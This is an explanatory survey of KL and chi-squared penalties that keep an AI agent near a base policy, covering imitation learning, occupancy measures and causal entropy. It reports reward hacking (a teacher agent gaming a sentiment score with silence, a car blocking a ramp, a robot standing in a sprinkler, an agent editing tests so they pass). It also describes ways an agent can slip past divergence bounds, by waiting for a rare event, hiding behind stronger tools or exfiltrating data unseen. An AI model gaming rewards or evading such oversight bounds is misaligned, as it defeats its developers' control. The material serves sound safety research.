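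The proof pairs each program in the imitator's collection with a modified copy that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues the utility. The copy is at most Δ bits longer, where Δ is the number of bits above, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. The two make the same predictions before E, so no amount of training data changes the ratio of their weights. When E happens, the modified copies together hold at least a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's total weight. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the utility-seeking policy gives it. This holds for each sequence, not just on average, so even a cap of Δ bits on every run would allow the utility-seeking policy.

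The formula doesn't include how much longer the agent will run. If Δ were 200 bits, a limit of 0.001 bits per token would add up to that amount after 200,000 tokens, and the agent could then pursue its reward indefinitely. It could also copy the imitator while it waited for a suitable event, which would add no divergence.

More training data helps only by including more of the simple events, so that the next new event takes a longer program to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

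Real language models aren't ideal Bayesian imitators, which no computer can run. The theorem also shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it. The claim that nearly maximal reward is harmful is a separate assumption, though a plausible one for an agent that could take control of its own reward. The result is therefore a reason to be suspicious of imitators as base policies, but experiments are needed to show how much it matters in practice.

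### The teacher experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, and an unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's replies. After each reply, the teacher's reward was a second model's score of how positive the student sounded. Mixtral was also the base policy. The teacher had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) for an episode of 256 tokens.

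With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and its empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the episode. Starting both habits used up nats early on, but continuing them used very few more. Ten nats weren't enough for the change in spacing, and the teacher was silent less reliably, but it still used almost all of its budget on silence.

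GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as a judge, preferred the base model's transcripts to the 10-nat teacher's in 84.7% of comparisons, and to the 20-nat teacher's in 88.7%. When the episode was doubled in length with the same budget, silence was about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The behaviour was therefore at least as strange, even though the divergence per token was smaller.

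Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from real conversations than from the model of them. This is good evidence that an optimizer can find simple, odd behaviour that an imitator hasn't ruled out, but weaker evidence for the whole theorem. The experiment used one environment and seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. The theorem's argument also requires the behaviour to be simple because it is optimal, and silence was simple for other reasons.

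An online commenter on the work of Cohen and colleagues suggested applying the penalty at several scales, so that both each token and a summary of the conversation must look normal. This adds nothing if the summaries are compared with the same base policy, because a summary can't diverge from it more than the full run does. It might help to compare the summaries with a separate reference, such as summaries of real lessons.

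Total variation distance, the largest difference in the probabilities that two policies assign to any event, would give a weaker guarantee than KL divergence. A limit of 0.05 on that distance lets an agent take a forbidden action in 5% of runs even if the base policy never takes it.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy as a remedy. It keeps a set of the most credible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.44, 0.22 and 0.11, the policy uses 0.11. When the models disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remaining probability is the chance that the imitator asks the person what to do.

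If the set includes the true model of the person, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. An agent within B bits of the imitator is therefore also within B bits of the person, and it cannot take an action that the person would never take.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) introduced the design in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* and proved that requests for help become rarer over time. They simulated an assistant at a travel agency whose clients leave if its restaurant suggestions stop matching their tastes. The assistant chose among about half a million models of the human agent. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 trials.

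The bound in the proof is far less useful. It limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, and in this example the limit is about 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weight. The guarantee also requires the true model to be among the candidates, which is hard to ensure when modelling a real person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for large language models. An agent that regularly stops to ask is also less useful.

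### Capping the divergence at each step

A developer who already has a fairly safe model can limit a stronger one without retraining either. In *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, a forum post, Bostock proposes mixing the two models' probabilities for each token, giving the stronger model only as much weight as a fixed KL limit allows. By the chain rule, these per-token limits add up to a bound on the whole run. A limit of 0.01 bits per token allows 10 bits over 1,000 tokens, enough to raise the probability of an event from one in a million to 55%. Bostock admits that the resulting bound on the chance of an AI takeover is weak, and that security measures adequate for the weaker model might fail against the mixture.

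*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to real language models to stop them copying protected books. It uses a safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the method picks the distribution closest to the stronger model's among those within a set divergence of the safe model's. With a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model and a 70-billion-parameter stronger model, it removed at least 75% of the excess copying and scored 0.53 for factual accuracy, against 0.09 for the safe model alone. It ran about 1.1 times slower than the stronger model.

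The formal guarantee contributes less to this result than it might seem to. The lowest cap tested was 0.1 bits per token, or 20 bits for a 200-token reply, which is enough to make an event certain when it has a one-in-a-million chance under the safe model. The bound does restrict events that are far less likely than that, such as writing out a long passage the safe model has never seen. If the passage has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ under the safe model, a 20-bit cap limits the chance of copying it to about 4%.

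A comment published with Bostock's post objects that a bound on divergence can still allow a harmful act that is very rare under the safe model. If the safe model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of stabbing someone, a model that is certain to do so diverges from it by only 40 bits, and a limit of 5 bits allows a 14% chance. The commenter suggests letting the stronger model choose only from the actions that make up the most likely 98% of the safe model's distribution.

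The filter would block a single rare action if the safe model's other choices are clearly more likely, but it works less well on sequences. Suppose a harmful command takes 20 tokens, and each passes the filter because the safe model gives it a 10% chance. The safe model would write the command once in 10²⁰ attempts, but the stronger model could write it every time. Doing so would use 66 bits of a KL budget for the whole run.

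### Budgets that change during a run

Bostock also asks what happens if the system can diverge more from the base policy on some tokens than on others, since it can see whether it has already taken an unlikely action and plan around that. The same question arises after a lucky observation, such as a password that someone left in a file. The answer depends on how the harness tracks the divergence.

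If the only limit is an average KL divergence of 5 bits over all runs, the agent can copy the base policy until it sees an observation that occurs in one run in 1,000, then diverge by 5,000 bits. Limiting each run separately prevents this. He et al. subtract each step's full KL divergence from the run's budget, whichever token is sampled, and carry any unused budget forward. The total stays within the limit in every run, so the average does too.

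Saving unused allowance still makes a large difference to any one decision. With a fixed cap of 0.01 bits per token, the agent can raise a token's probability from one in a million to about one in 900. If it first saves its allowance by matching the base policy for 500 tokens, it can use 5 bits at once and raise the same token's probability to 29%. In a study by He and colleagues, saving gave a better trade-off between copying and quality than either a fixed cap or a lump sum available from the start. For an agent with one dangerous command, a fixed cap may be the safer choice.

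Another method subtracts the log-ratio of the action the agent took from the budget. Cohen and colleagues did this in the teacher experiment. An action that is less likely under the agent than under the base policy has a negative log-ratio, so it adds to the remaining budget. The remaining budget can also fall below zero, and then the average may exceed the initial budget.

Suppose an agent has a budget of 5 bits and up to five chances to take an action that the base policy would take one time in a million. It risks its whole budget at each chance. The first attempt succeeds with probability 0.29. If it fails, the budget rises to 5.5 bits and the agent tries again with a slightly higher probability of success. A success exceeds the budget by about 13 bits, but by then the action has happened. Over five chances, the probability of success is about 0.89, whereas a true 5-bit bound would allow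 0.34. The actual divergence is about 15 bits.

Forbidding any action whose log-ratio exceeds the remaining balance fixes this. It enforces the stronger cap, so no run can exceed 5 bits in total, and the event is at most 32 times as likely as under the base policy.

None of these accounts covers more than one run. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Aloni Cohen, 2025) shows that a model can meet a cap of k bits on every prompt and still reveal k bits of its training data each time, so a user can recover the data verbatim by asking repeatedly. Likewise, an agent with a 29% chance of causing an accident in one run has a 97% chance of causing at least one over ten independent runs.

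### Powerful tools behind cheap calls

A small divergence can have a large effect. In Bostock's example, a disease has only two available drugs, so a single bit determines the treatment. Tools let an agent cause much larger effects with the same number of bits.

Suppose an agent has to timetable a hospital's operations. It can write the timetable by hand or call a solver, a program that searches a huge number of timetables and returns the best. The base policy calls the solver in one run in eight, and the agent always does. That choice adds log₂ 8, or 3 bits, to the agent's divergence from the base policy. The solver's search adds nothing, because the solver responds in the same way whichever policy calls it.

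The event bound holds as long as p is the probability that the base policy causes the event with the same tools as the agent. The base policy also has the solver, so it finds the best timetable in about one run in eight. The agent raises that probability from 1/8 to 1, which takes exactly 3 bits. A handwritten timetable has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being the best, and raising that probability to 1 would take about 40 bits. An engineer who estimated p from handwritten timetables, before installing the solver, would wrongly conclude that the agent could find the best timetable in at most 9% of runs.

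The agent also has to specify what the tool should search for. If the base policy would write a particular harmful objective once in a billion runs, requesting it every time adds 30 bits to the divergence. A harmful result that follows from an ordinary request requires much less divergence. If the best timetable by the stated rules leaves the night shift without a surgeon, the agent needs only the 3 bits for calling the solver.

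The tool may be a stronger AI model. A small agent might always pass it the whole task in one sentence that the base policy would write half the time, which adds one bit to the agent's measured divergence. Everything the stronger model does in response counts as part of the environment, so a bound on the small agent's choices doesn't restrict it. If the stronger model causes a disaster in 10% of the runs in which it gets that request, the request leads to disaster in 5% of the base policy's runs and 10% of the agent's.

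## Comparing where agents end up instead of what they choose

The total of the action terms depends on how differently two agents choose, not on how much those choices matter. Researchers can instead compare the results of the runs or the situations in which the agents spend their time.

### Outcomes and occupancy measures

An outcome is a summary of a run, such as whether the tests pass at the end. The outcome divergence is the KL divergence between two agents' distributions over outcomes. If both agents face the same environment, it is at most the total of the action terms, by the data-processing inequality. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) groups a model's responses into classes and uses the chain rule to find the exact gap. Applied to runs grouped by outcome, the same rule gives

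D(runs) = D(outcomes) + avg[D(runs with the same outcome)].

The last term is the divergence that an outcome measure ignores.

An occupancy measure describes the whole run instead of its end. It gives the share of time that an agent spends in each state, or in each combination of state and action. A state might be the current contents of a code repository. *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (2026) averages over the steps of a fixed-length episode. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study runs with no fixed end and discount later steps:

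m(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. The same distribution results from stopping a run with probability 1 − γ after each step, then noting the state and action at that moment. This is a partly random summary of the run, so the data-processing inequality applies again. The choice at step t can affect the summary only if the run lasts that long, which has probability γᵗ. Therefore, if m₀ is the base policy's occupancy measure,

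D(m‖m₀) ≤ Σₜ γᵗ avg[D(π(· | hₜ)‖π₀(· | hₜ))].

The occupancy divergence is at most the discounted total of the action terms.

### How noise hides a choice

Suppose an agent can take action A, which normally leads to result X, or action B, which normally leads to result Y. Noise swaps the result with probability 0.4. The base policy picks each action half the time, and the agent always picks A. Their choices diverge by log₂ 2, or 1 bit. But the agent gets X only 60% of the time, against 50% for the base policy, so the outcome divergence is

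0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.158 − 0.129 = 0.029 bits.

The other 0.97 bits are the divergence between the agents' choices in runs with the same result. To have 100-to-1 evidence that the runs came from the agent, an observer who saw the choices would need about seven runs on average, while one who saw only the results would need about 230.

*Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) surveys limits on how much divergence can remain after noise. If noise swaps two results with probability δ, at most (1 − 2δ)² of the KL divergence remains, whatever the two policies are. In this example, that is 4%. If a second step swaps the result with the same probability, the limit falls to 0.16%.

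A difference between policies that is hard to detect from one noisy result can be easier to detect from many. If each policy chooses once per run and the environment then returns 100 independent noisy results of that choice, the policies' distributions over lists of results diverge by about 0.92 bits.

### How small differences add up

Small differences in an agent's choices can also lead to very different outcomes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that is only slightly more likely than the base policy to give a little less insulin at each step, yet the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

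They also construct a four-state example, two states of which are enough to show the effect. The agent nearly always starts in a good state. At each step it can stay there or move to a bad state, from which it can't return. The base policy moves with probability 1% and the new agent with probability 2%. With γ = 0.99, the share of time in the bad state rises from 50% to 67%. The measures of divergence are:

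| Measure | Bits |
|---|---|
| Average action term per step | 0.0019 |
| Occupancy divergence | 0.081 |
| Discounted total of the action terms | 0.19 |

The occupancy divergence is 43 times the average action term but less than half the total. The small change in action probabilities therefore looks harmless only when averaged over steps. If γ moves closer to 1 and the probabilities of leaving shrink in proportion, the average falls towards zero, but the total stays near 0.19 bits and the new agent still spends two thirds of its time in the bad state.

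Laidlaw and colleagues use this example to prove that a penalty on the average action divergence can't guarantee that the agent does at least as well as the base policy. The result holds for KL divergence and a wide family of similar measures, and for any fixed rule that converts the average into a penalty. But the proof relies on the average becoming tiny, so it doesn't rule out getting this guarantee from a penalty on the total divergence.

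Both conventions are in use. *mini-psych-agent* (2026), which compares language-model agents with a model of human choices, divides each run's divergence by the number of decisions in the run. This makes long and short runs easier to compare, but the result is on a different scale from an occupancy divergence.

*DICE* (2026) proves that if the probability of any set of actions differs between two policies by at most δ at each step, then the differences in occupancy, summed over all states, come to at most 2γδ/(1 − γ). The proof runs both policies with the same random numbers. They stay in the same state until they first choose different actions, which has probability at most δ at each step. In the two-state example, the true sum is 0.33 and the limit is 1.98. No two policies can differ by more than 2, so the limit is almost uninformative for a run this long.

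Shifts in occupancy also matter when developers train a team of language models one at a time, because each update changes the text that the other models receive. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the worst-case error grows with the square of the number of models if developers keep reusing runs from before the first update, but only in proportion to that number if they collect new runs after each update. The paper's method, which collects new runs after each update, beat the alternatives by 7.1% on average.

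### When the two measures agree

For a language model that receives one prompt and gives one reply, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that action and occupancy divergence are the same. They also prove a lemma for a model that writes token by token. The two KL divergences are equal under two conditions:

- The environment is deterministic.
- Exactly one sequence of actions leads to each state.

A model that only appends tokens meets both conditions if the state is the text so far, because the text records every token that led to it. The ratio of two models' probabilities of reaching a text is then the product of their probability ratios for each token, as Cai and colleagues also derive. The lemma uses the discounted total of the action terms. Their average would be 100 times smaller than the occupancy divergence at γ = 0.99.

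An agent that calls tools with random outputs violates the first condition, but that condition is stricter than necessary. If the state is the complete log, including every tool output, the two divergences are still equal because the environment's probabilities cancel, as they do in the chain rule. The divergences can differ when several histories lead to the same state, such as when two sequences of edits produce identical code.

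Abichandani and colleagues use the history as the state, which makes occupancy divergence equal to the discounted action total. Occupancy divergence is a distinct measure only if someone decides which parts of the history to leave out of the state.

### Chi-squared divergence and imperfect rewards

Laidlaw and colleagues use occupancy measures to prevent reward hacking. They define reward hacking as optimizing an imperfect reward, or proxy, until the agent does worse on the true reward than the base policy does. They assume the two rewards have correlation r over the states and actions the base policy visits. In ordinary traffic, for instance, higher average speeds tend to go with shorter commutes.

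Their guarantee uses the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(m‖m₀) = Σ m(s, a)²/m₀(s, a) − 1,

which is the average, over the agent's states and actions, of the ratio m/m₀, minus one. If each reward's gain over the base policy is in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

To prove this, they rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. They then subtract r times the true reward from the proxy, leaving a remainder with variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the base policy to the agent can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the base policy times √χ². Applying this bound to the remainder gives the result.

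Suppose r is 0.8 and χ² is 0.25. A proxy gain of 0.4 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. A proxy gain of 0.2 guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.125. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) calculate the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. This gives a tighter guarantee, raising the first figure from 0.125 to 0.14.

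Chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than KL divergence to states that the base policy rarely visits. If an agent spends 5% of its time in a state where the base policy spends one millionth, the KL divergence is at least 0.71 bits and χ² is about 2,500. If the base policy spends only one billionth of its time there, the KL divergence rises to 1.2 bits and χ² to 2.5 million.

A bound on χ² therefore limits time spent in rare states more tightly than a bound on KL divergence does. Keeping the best 1/32 of a distribution gives a KL divergence of 5 bits and a χ² of 31. A KL bound of 5 bits lets the share of time in a one-in-a-million state rise to 29%, while a χ² bound of 31 lets it rise only to 0.56%. If the agent visits any state that the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee.

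Occupancy measures give shares of time, not probabilities that something ever happens. If an agent deletes a database in every run, but the deletion takes only one step out of 1,000, it makes up just 0.1% of an undiscounted occupancy measure. The deletion counts at later steps only if the state records that the database is gone.

### Experiments with occupancy penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five settings, each with a proxy reward and a separate true reward:

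- **Traffic:** The agent controls some of the cars where a ramp joins a motorway. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is based on commuting time. Without a penalty, a car learned to block the ramp so that traffic on the motorway could move faster.
- **Pandemic:** The agent sets the level of lockdown. The proxy omits the political cost.
- **Glucose:** The agent gives insulin to a simulated patient. The proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
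- **Tomatoes:** A robot waters plants in a small grid. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the plants look watered.
- **Language model:** A model with 1.4 billion parameters answers prompts. A 70-million-parameter model supplies the proxy reward, and an 8-billion-parameter model stands in for the true one.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best strength for each type of penalty. Higher is better. The occupancy columns use states and actions together.

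| Setting | No penalty | Base policy | Action KL | Action χ² | Occupancy KL | Occupancy χ² | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
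| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – | – |

The glucose result is the best evidence for occupancy penalties. Action penalties did not improve on the base policy, while the χ² occupancy penalty closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. In the pandemic setting it closed only 11%. In traffic, occupancy penalties did only slightly better than action penalties.

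Leaving actions out of the occupancy measure raised the best pandemic score to −10.24 but lowered the χ² score in traffic to −2.18 thousand, barely better than the base policy's.

Occupancy and action penalties are equivalent for single replies, so the language-model experiment doesn't compare them. Its results do suggest that χ² is more reliable than KL. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, models trained with a χ² penalty beat the base model in 52.0–54.0% of comparisons, depending on the training run. The range for KL was 11.9–53.8%, because one run ended in reward hacking. None of the experiments tested a language-model agent with tools, where Laidlaw and colleagues expect occupancy and action penalties to differ.

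The best penalty strengths were chosen using the true reward, which Liu and colleagues point out a developer wouldn't have. The wrong strength can make the agent perform much worse. In the glucose setting, raising the coefficient of the χ² occupancy penalty from 0.025 to 0.05 lowered the score from −50.9 thousand to −113.3 thousand, far below the base policy. Strengthening a perfectly enforced penalty should push the agent back towards the base policy, so the training or the divergence estimate probably went wrong.

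### Estimating occupancy divergence

Action terms can be calculated directly from the two models' output probabilities. Occupancies are harder to calculate because they depend on everything the environment might do. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio between the two policies' occupancies with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the base policy's.

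Suppose the agent spends 3% of its time in some state and the base policy spends 1%. A discriminator trained on equal amounts of data from both should ideally put the odds at 3 to 1 that an example of this state came from the agent. It outputs the logarithm of these odds, which is also the logarithm of m/m₀. Averaging m/m₀ − 1 over the agent's data then gives an estimate of χ². During training, the algorithm reduces the agent's reward for each state and action in proportion to the estimated ratio, then updates the discriminator as the agent changes.

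The estimate is least reliable for states the base policy rarely visits, which is also where χ² is most sensitive. A sample of 100,000 steps from the base policy will probably contain no examples of a one-in-a-million state, so the network has to extrapolate the ratio from similar states. An error of 1 in the ratio's natural logarithm changes the ratio by a factor of about 2.7.

Laidlaw and colleagues also ignore the top and bottom 1% of values when they estimate χ², because outliers make it unstable. If an agent spends 0.5% of its time in a state that it visits 5,000 times as often as the base policy does, that state should add 25 to χ², but the trimming can remove this contribution. They also cap the penalty for any one state and action, because training crashed with numerical errors without the cap.

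In the glucose setting, they compared the discriminator's output with the correct log-ratio and found it accurate. But Liu and colleagues found that the original method trained the discriminator too little, and that its agents still visited states and actions that the base policy never reached. Training the discriminator more reduced this. They also prove that the error in the estimated ratio shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of samples. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data. In the pandemic and glucose settings, they found no states that the base policy never reached, but they warn that the discriminator may have missed rare ones.

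### Which differences each measure misses

Differences that don't matter can dominate an action measure. Suppose the coding agent has to read ten files before it fixes a bug. The base policy reads them in random order, and the agent always reads them alphabetically. The alphabetical order adds log₂(10!), or 21.8 bits, to the action total, which is enough to make a one-in-a-million event certain. If the state is the contents of the repository, reading the files adds nothing to the occupancy divergence.

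Suppose the agent also sends customer data to an outside server. The repository is unchanged, so the same occupancy measure misses this too. Including network traffic in the state description would reveal it, but somebody would have to think of including it in advance. An occupancy measure therefore brings back part of the problem of listing every harmful side effect. The total of the action terms includes the command that sent the data, even if nobody was looking for it.

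Pass rates leave out even more about how agents behave. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 language models by the probabilities they gave to the actions in 500 recorded runs of a simulated household. Models with similar probabilities tended to act alike when they did the tasks themselves, even after the researchers controlled for success rate. On one task, a model and ten others all succeeded. Four of the five with the most similar probabilities took the same short route as the first model, while three of the five closest in size took longer routes.

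The method doesn't require new runs from each model, but its estimates are useful only for ranking divergences. In a test with eight models, the estimates put pairs of models in nearly the same order as the true divergence between their runs (rank correlation 0.95), but they were too high by a median factor of 7.5. A version that added up the log-ratios over each run before squaring the total gave estimates that were too high by a factor of 74.

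If a developer can name the event to prevent, and the outcome includes whether it happened, a bound on the outcome divergence limits the event's probability at least as tightly as the action total does. For events that nobody has named, the developer needs the action total. The outcome bound holds only for the environment in which the developer measured it. In the example with actions A and B, when the chance that noise swaps the result falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the outcome divergence rises from 0.03 to 0.53 bits, even though the agent makes the same choice.

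## Causal entropy and causal conditioning

Noise in the environment can obscure the effect of a choice on outcomes. The sum of the action terms avoids this problem because each term compares the two policies at the moment of choice, using only what the agent had seen by then. Including later observations would bring the environment's randomness back into the comparison. The distinction between earlier and later observations also matters when developers reward an agent for acting unpredictably, and when an agent draws conclusions from its own log.

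### Conditioning only on the past

Let a stand for all the actions in a run and o for all its observations. The causally conditioned probability of the actions is

π(a‖o) = Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ),

the product of each action's probability given the history before it. (In D(P‖Q), the double bar only separates two distributions.) For any fixed list of observations, these probabilities add up to one over all possible lists of actions. They describe how the agent would act if somebody fed it the observations from a script and ignored what it did. Cohen and colleagues' maximum over fixed observation sequences uses this distribution.

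The environment's side of the run is a similar product,

E(o‖a) = μ(o₀) × Πₜ E(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ),

and the probability of the whole run is

P(τ) = π(a‖o) × E(o‖a).

Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, a survey of the theory, describe this as the causal counterpart of the ordinary chain rule, P(a, o) = P(o) × P(a | o). It gives a compact formula for the action terms:

total of the action terms = avg[log₂ (π(a‖o)/π₀(a‖o))].

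The total of the action terms is therefore the KL divergence between two causally conditioned policies, averaged over the measured agent's runs.

The ordinary conditional probability, P(a | o), is instead the product of each action's probability given the earlier actions and all the observations, including those that came after the action. It is useful for inferring what an agent probably did from how things turned out, but it doesn't describe how the agent chose.

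In the earlier example, the agent always picks A and the base policy picks A or B equally often. A normally leads to X and B to Y, but noise swaps the result 10% of the time. So 90% of the base policy's runs that end in X began with A, which makes the ordinary conditional probability of A given X 0.9. The causally conditioned probability is still 0.5, because the base policy chooses before there is a result.

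| Chance that noise swaps the result | Base policy's ordinary probability of A given X | Divergence with ordinary conditioning | Divergence with causal conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.97 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| 0 | 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Without noise, the result is X only when the agent picks A, under either policy. An engineer who sorted the logs by result and compared actions within each group would therefore find no difference between these two policies.

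### Directed information

Causal conditioning comes from the study of two-way communication. Hans Marko developed directional measures of information in the 1960s and applied them to the behaviour of two monkeys. James Massey gave directed information its present definition in 1990, and Gerhard Kramer developed causal conditioning in a 1998 thesis. The directed information from observations to actions is

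I(o→a) = Σₜ I(o₀, …, oₜ; aₜ | a₀, …, aₜ₋₁).

Each term is the average number of bits that the observations so far reveal about the next action, beyond what the earlier actions reveal.

Directed information, I(o→a), is also a KL divergence. It equals the total of the action terms when the base policy is blind, meaning that it ignores observations but produces each list of actions as often as the agent does overall. If the test suite passes half the time, and the agent stops after a pass and edits the code after a failure, the directed information is 1 bit. Tiomkin and Tishby (2017), in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, look for the policy that minimises directed information while earning a given reward.

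Massey showed that the directed information in the two directions adds up to the mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one sequence from the other, regardless of order. When noise swaps the result 10% of the time, the base policy's action and its result have 0.53 bits of mutual information, all of it directed from the action to the result.

The direction of directed information reflects timing, not necessarily cause. Tsur and colleagues give an example in which one sequence consists of fair coin flips and the other reveals each flip one step early. Over 100 steps the sequences share 99 bits, all directed from the early reports to the flips. Similarly, there is directed information from a good weather forecast to the weather, even though the forecast doesn't cause the weather.

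### Causal entropy and the entropy of a whole run

The entropy of a distribution is the average of −log₂ of the probability, and it measures how unpredictable the outcome is. Causal entropy measures only the unpredictability of the agent's choices:

H(a‖o) = avg[−log₂ π(a‖o)].

Causal entropy is the sum, over steps, of the entropy of the next action given the history. Conditioning on the whole observation sequence instead can only lower this sum. In the example with 10% noise, the base policy's causal entropy is 1 bit, but the entropy of its action given the result is 0.47 bits.

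The entropy of a whole run also includes the environment's randomness, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*:

H(run) = H(a‖o) + avg[−log₂ E(o‖a)].

Suppose an agent takes one action. It can read a local file, which always gives the same text, or search the web, which returns one of eight pages with equal probability. There are nine possible runs. Whole-run entropy is highest when all nine are equally likely, so an agent that maximizes it searches with probability 8/9. An agent that maximizes causal entropy instead searches with probability 1/2.

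| Probability of searching | Causal entropy | Environment's entropy | Whole-run entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 1.5 bits | 2.5 bits |
| 8/9 | 0.50 bits | 2.67 bits | 3.17 bits |

The first agent makes more predictable choices than the second, yet its runs are more varied. Gleave and Toyer warn that maximizing whole-run entropy favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky results. For example, rewarding a coding agent for whole-run entropy would encourage it to run flaky tests, because their results vary at random.

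### The maximum causal entropy principle

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) uses causal entropy to infer what someone wants from how they act. It describes behaviour by features, such as the distance a driver covers on motorways and the number of turns they make. If the reward is a weighted sum of these features, any policy with the same average features as the driver earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. Many policies usually match the driver's averages, and the maximum causal entropy principle selects the one with the highest causal entropy, while holding the environment's probabilities fixed at their known values.

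Suppose that the state s contains everything relevant in the history, and that r(s, a) is the reward with the fitted weights. The selected policy satisfies three equations, which a program can solve backwards from the last step:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + avg[V(s′)]

V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp[Q(s, a) − V(s)].

Here s′ is the next state, Q is the value of taking an action, and V is the value of being in a state, which is zero after the last step. The logarithm of the sum of exponentials acts as a soft maximum. It is close to the largest Q when one action is much better than the rest, and higher than the largest Q when several are about equally good. Replacing it with an ordinary maximum would turn the first two equations into the Bellman equations for the best possible policy, so this version is called the soft Bellman recursion.

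The environment enters only through avg[V(s′)], an ordinary average over the next states. Using a soft maximum there too would make the agent optimistic, planning as if it could influence which next state occurs.

With no rewards, the agent in the search example gives both actions a Q of zero and takes each half the time. The eight possible pages don't raise the value of searching, because the environment picks the page. A maximum causal entropy agent is indifferent to the environment's randomness, but it prefers actions that leave it more choices, because the recursion assigns value to the choices it will make later. Suppose the search brings up a menu of eight links for the agent to choose from, while the local file leads to no further choice. The value of the menu is ln 8, so the agent searches with probability 8/9. If the menu loads only half the time, the average value of searching is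 half of ln 8 and the probability falls to 74%.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on a simulated helicopter, using five imperfect demonstrations of hovering. An earlier method performed badly because it looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations optimal, and no such reward existed. The controller based on the causal entropy model performed at least as well as the demonstrations. In a pursuit game with three players on a small grid, the model also predicted moves consistently better than a maximum-entropy model with ordinary conditioning. In *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart (2010) applied the approach to more than 100,000 miles of taxi driving.

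### A base policy in place of a uniform one

The soft Bellman recursion also works with a KL penalty in place of causal entropy, an approach that Tiomkin and Tishby call KL control. If the penalty is β times the total of the action terms in nats, the equation for Q stays the same and the other two become

V(s) = β ln Σₐ π₀(a | s) exp[Q(s, a)/β]

π(a | s) = π₀(a | s) exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s))/β].

In the earlier example, the base policy edits the test 1% of the time, and the suite passes 90% of the time after a code edit and always after a test edit. If a pass earns a reward of 1, the Q values are 0.9 for editing the code and 1 for editing the test. The agent then edits the test 7% of the time with β = 0.05 and 60% of the time with β = 0.02. When the penalty is weak, a difference of 0.1 in the average reward is enough to make the agent cheat in most runs.

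Causal entropy is closely related to the divergence from a uniform policy, which chooses every allowed action equally often. If there are always m allowed actions and every run has k steps, then

total of the action terms = k log₂ m − H(a‖o).

The first part is a constant, so maximizing causal entropy is the same as minimizing the divergence from the uniform policy.

Maximizing causal entropy and minimizing divergence from a uniform policy stop being the same if m varies between states. In the example where the menu always loads, a uniform policy searches with probability 1/2, and so does an agent that minimizes its divergence from that policy. An agent that maximizes causal entropy searches with probability 8/9.

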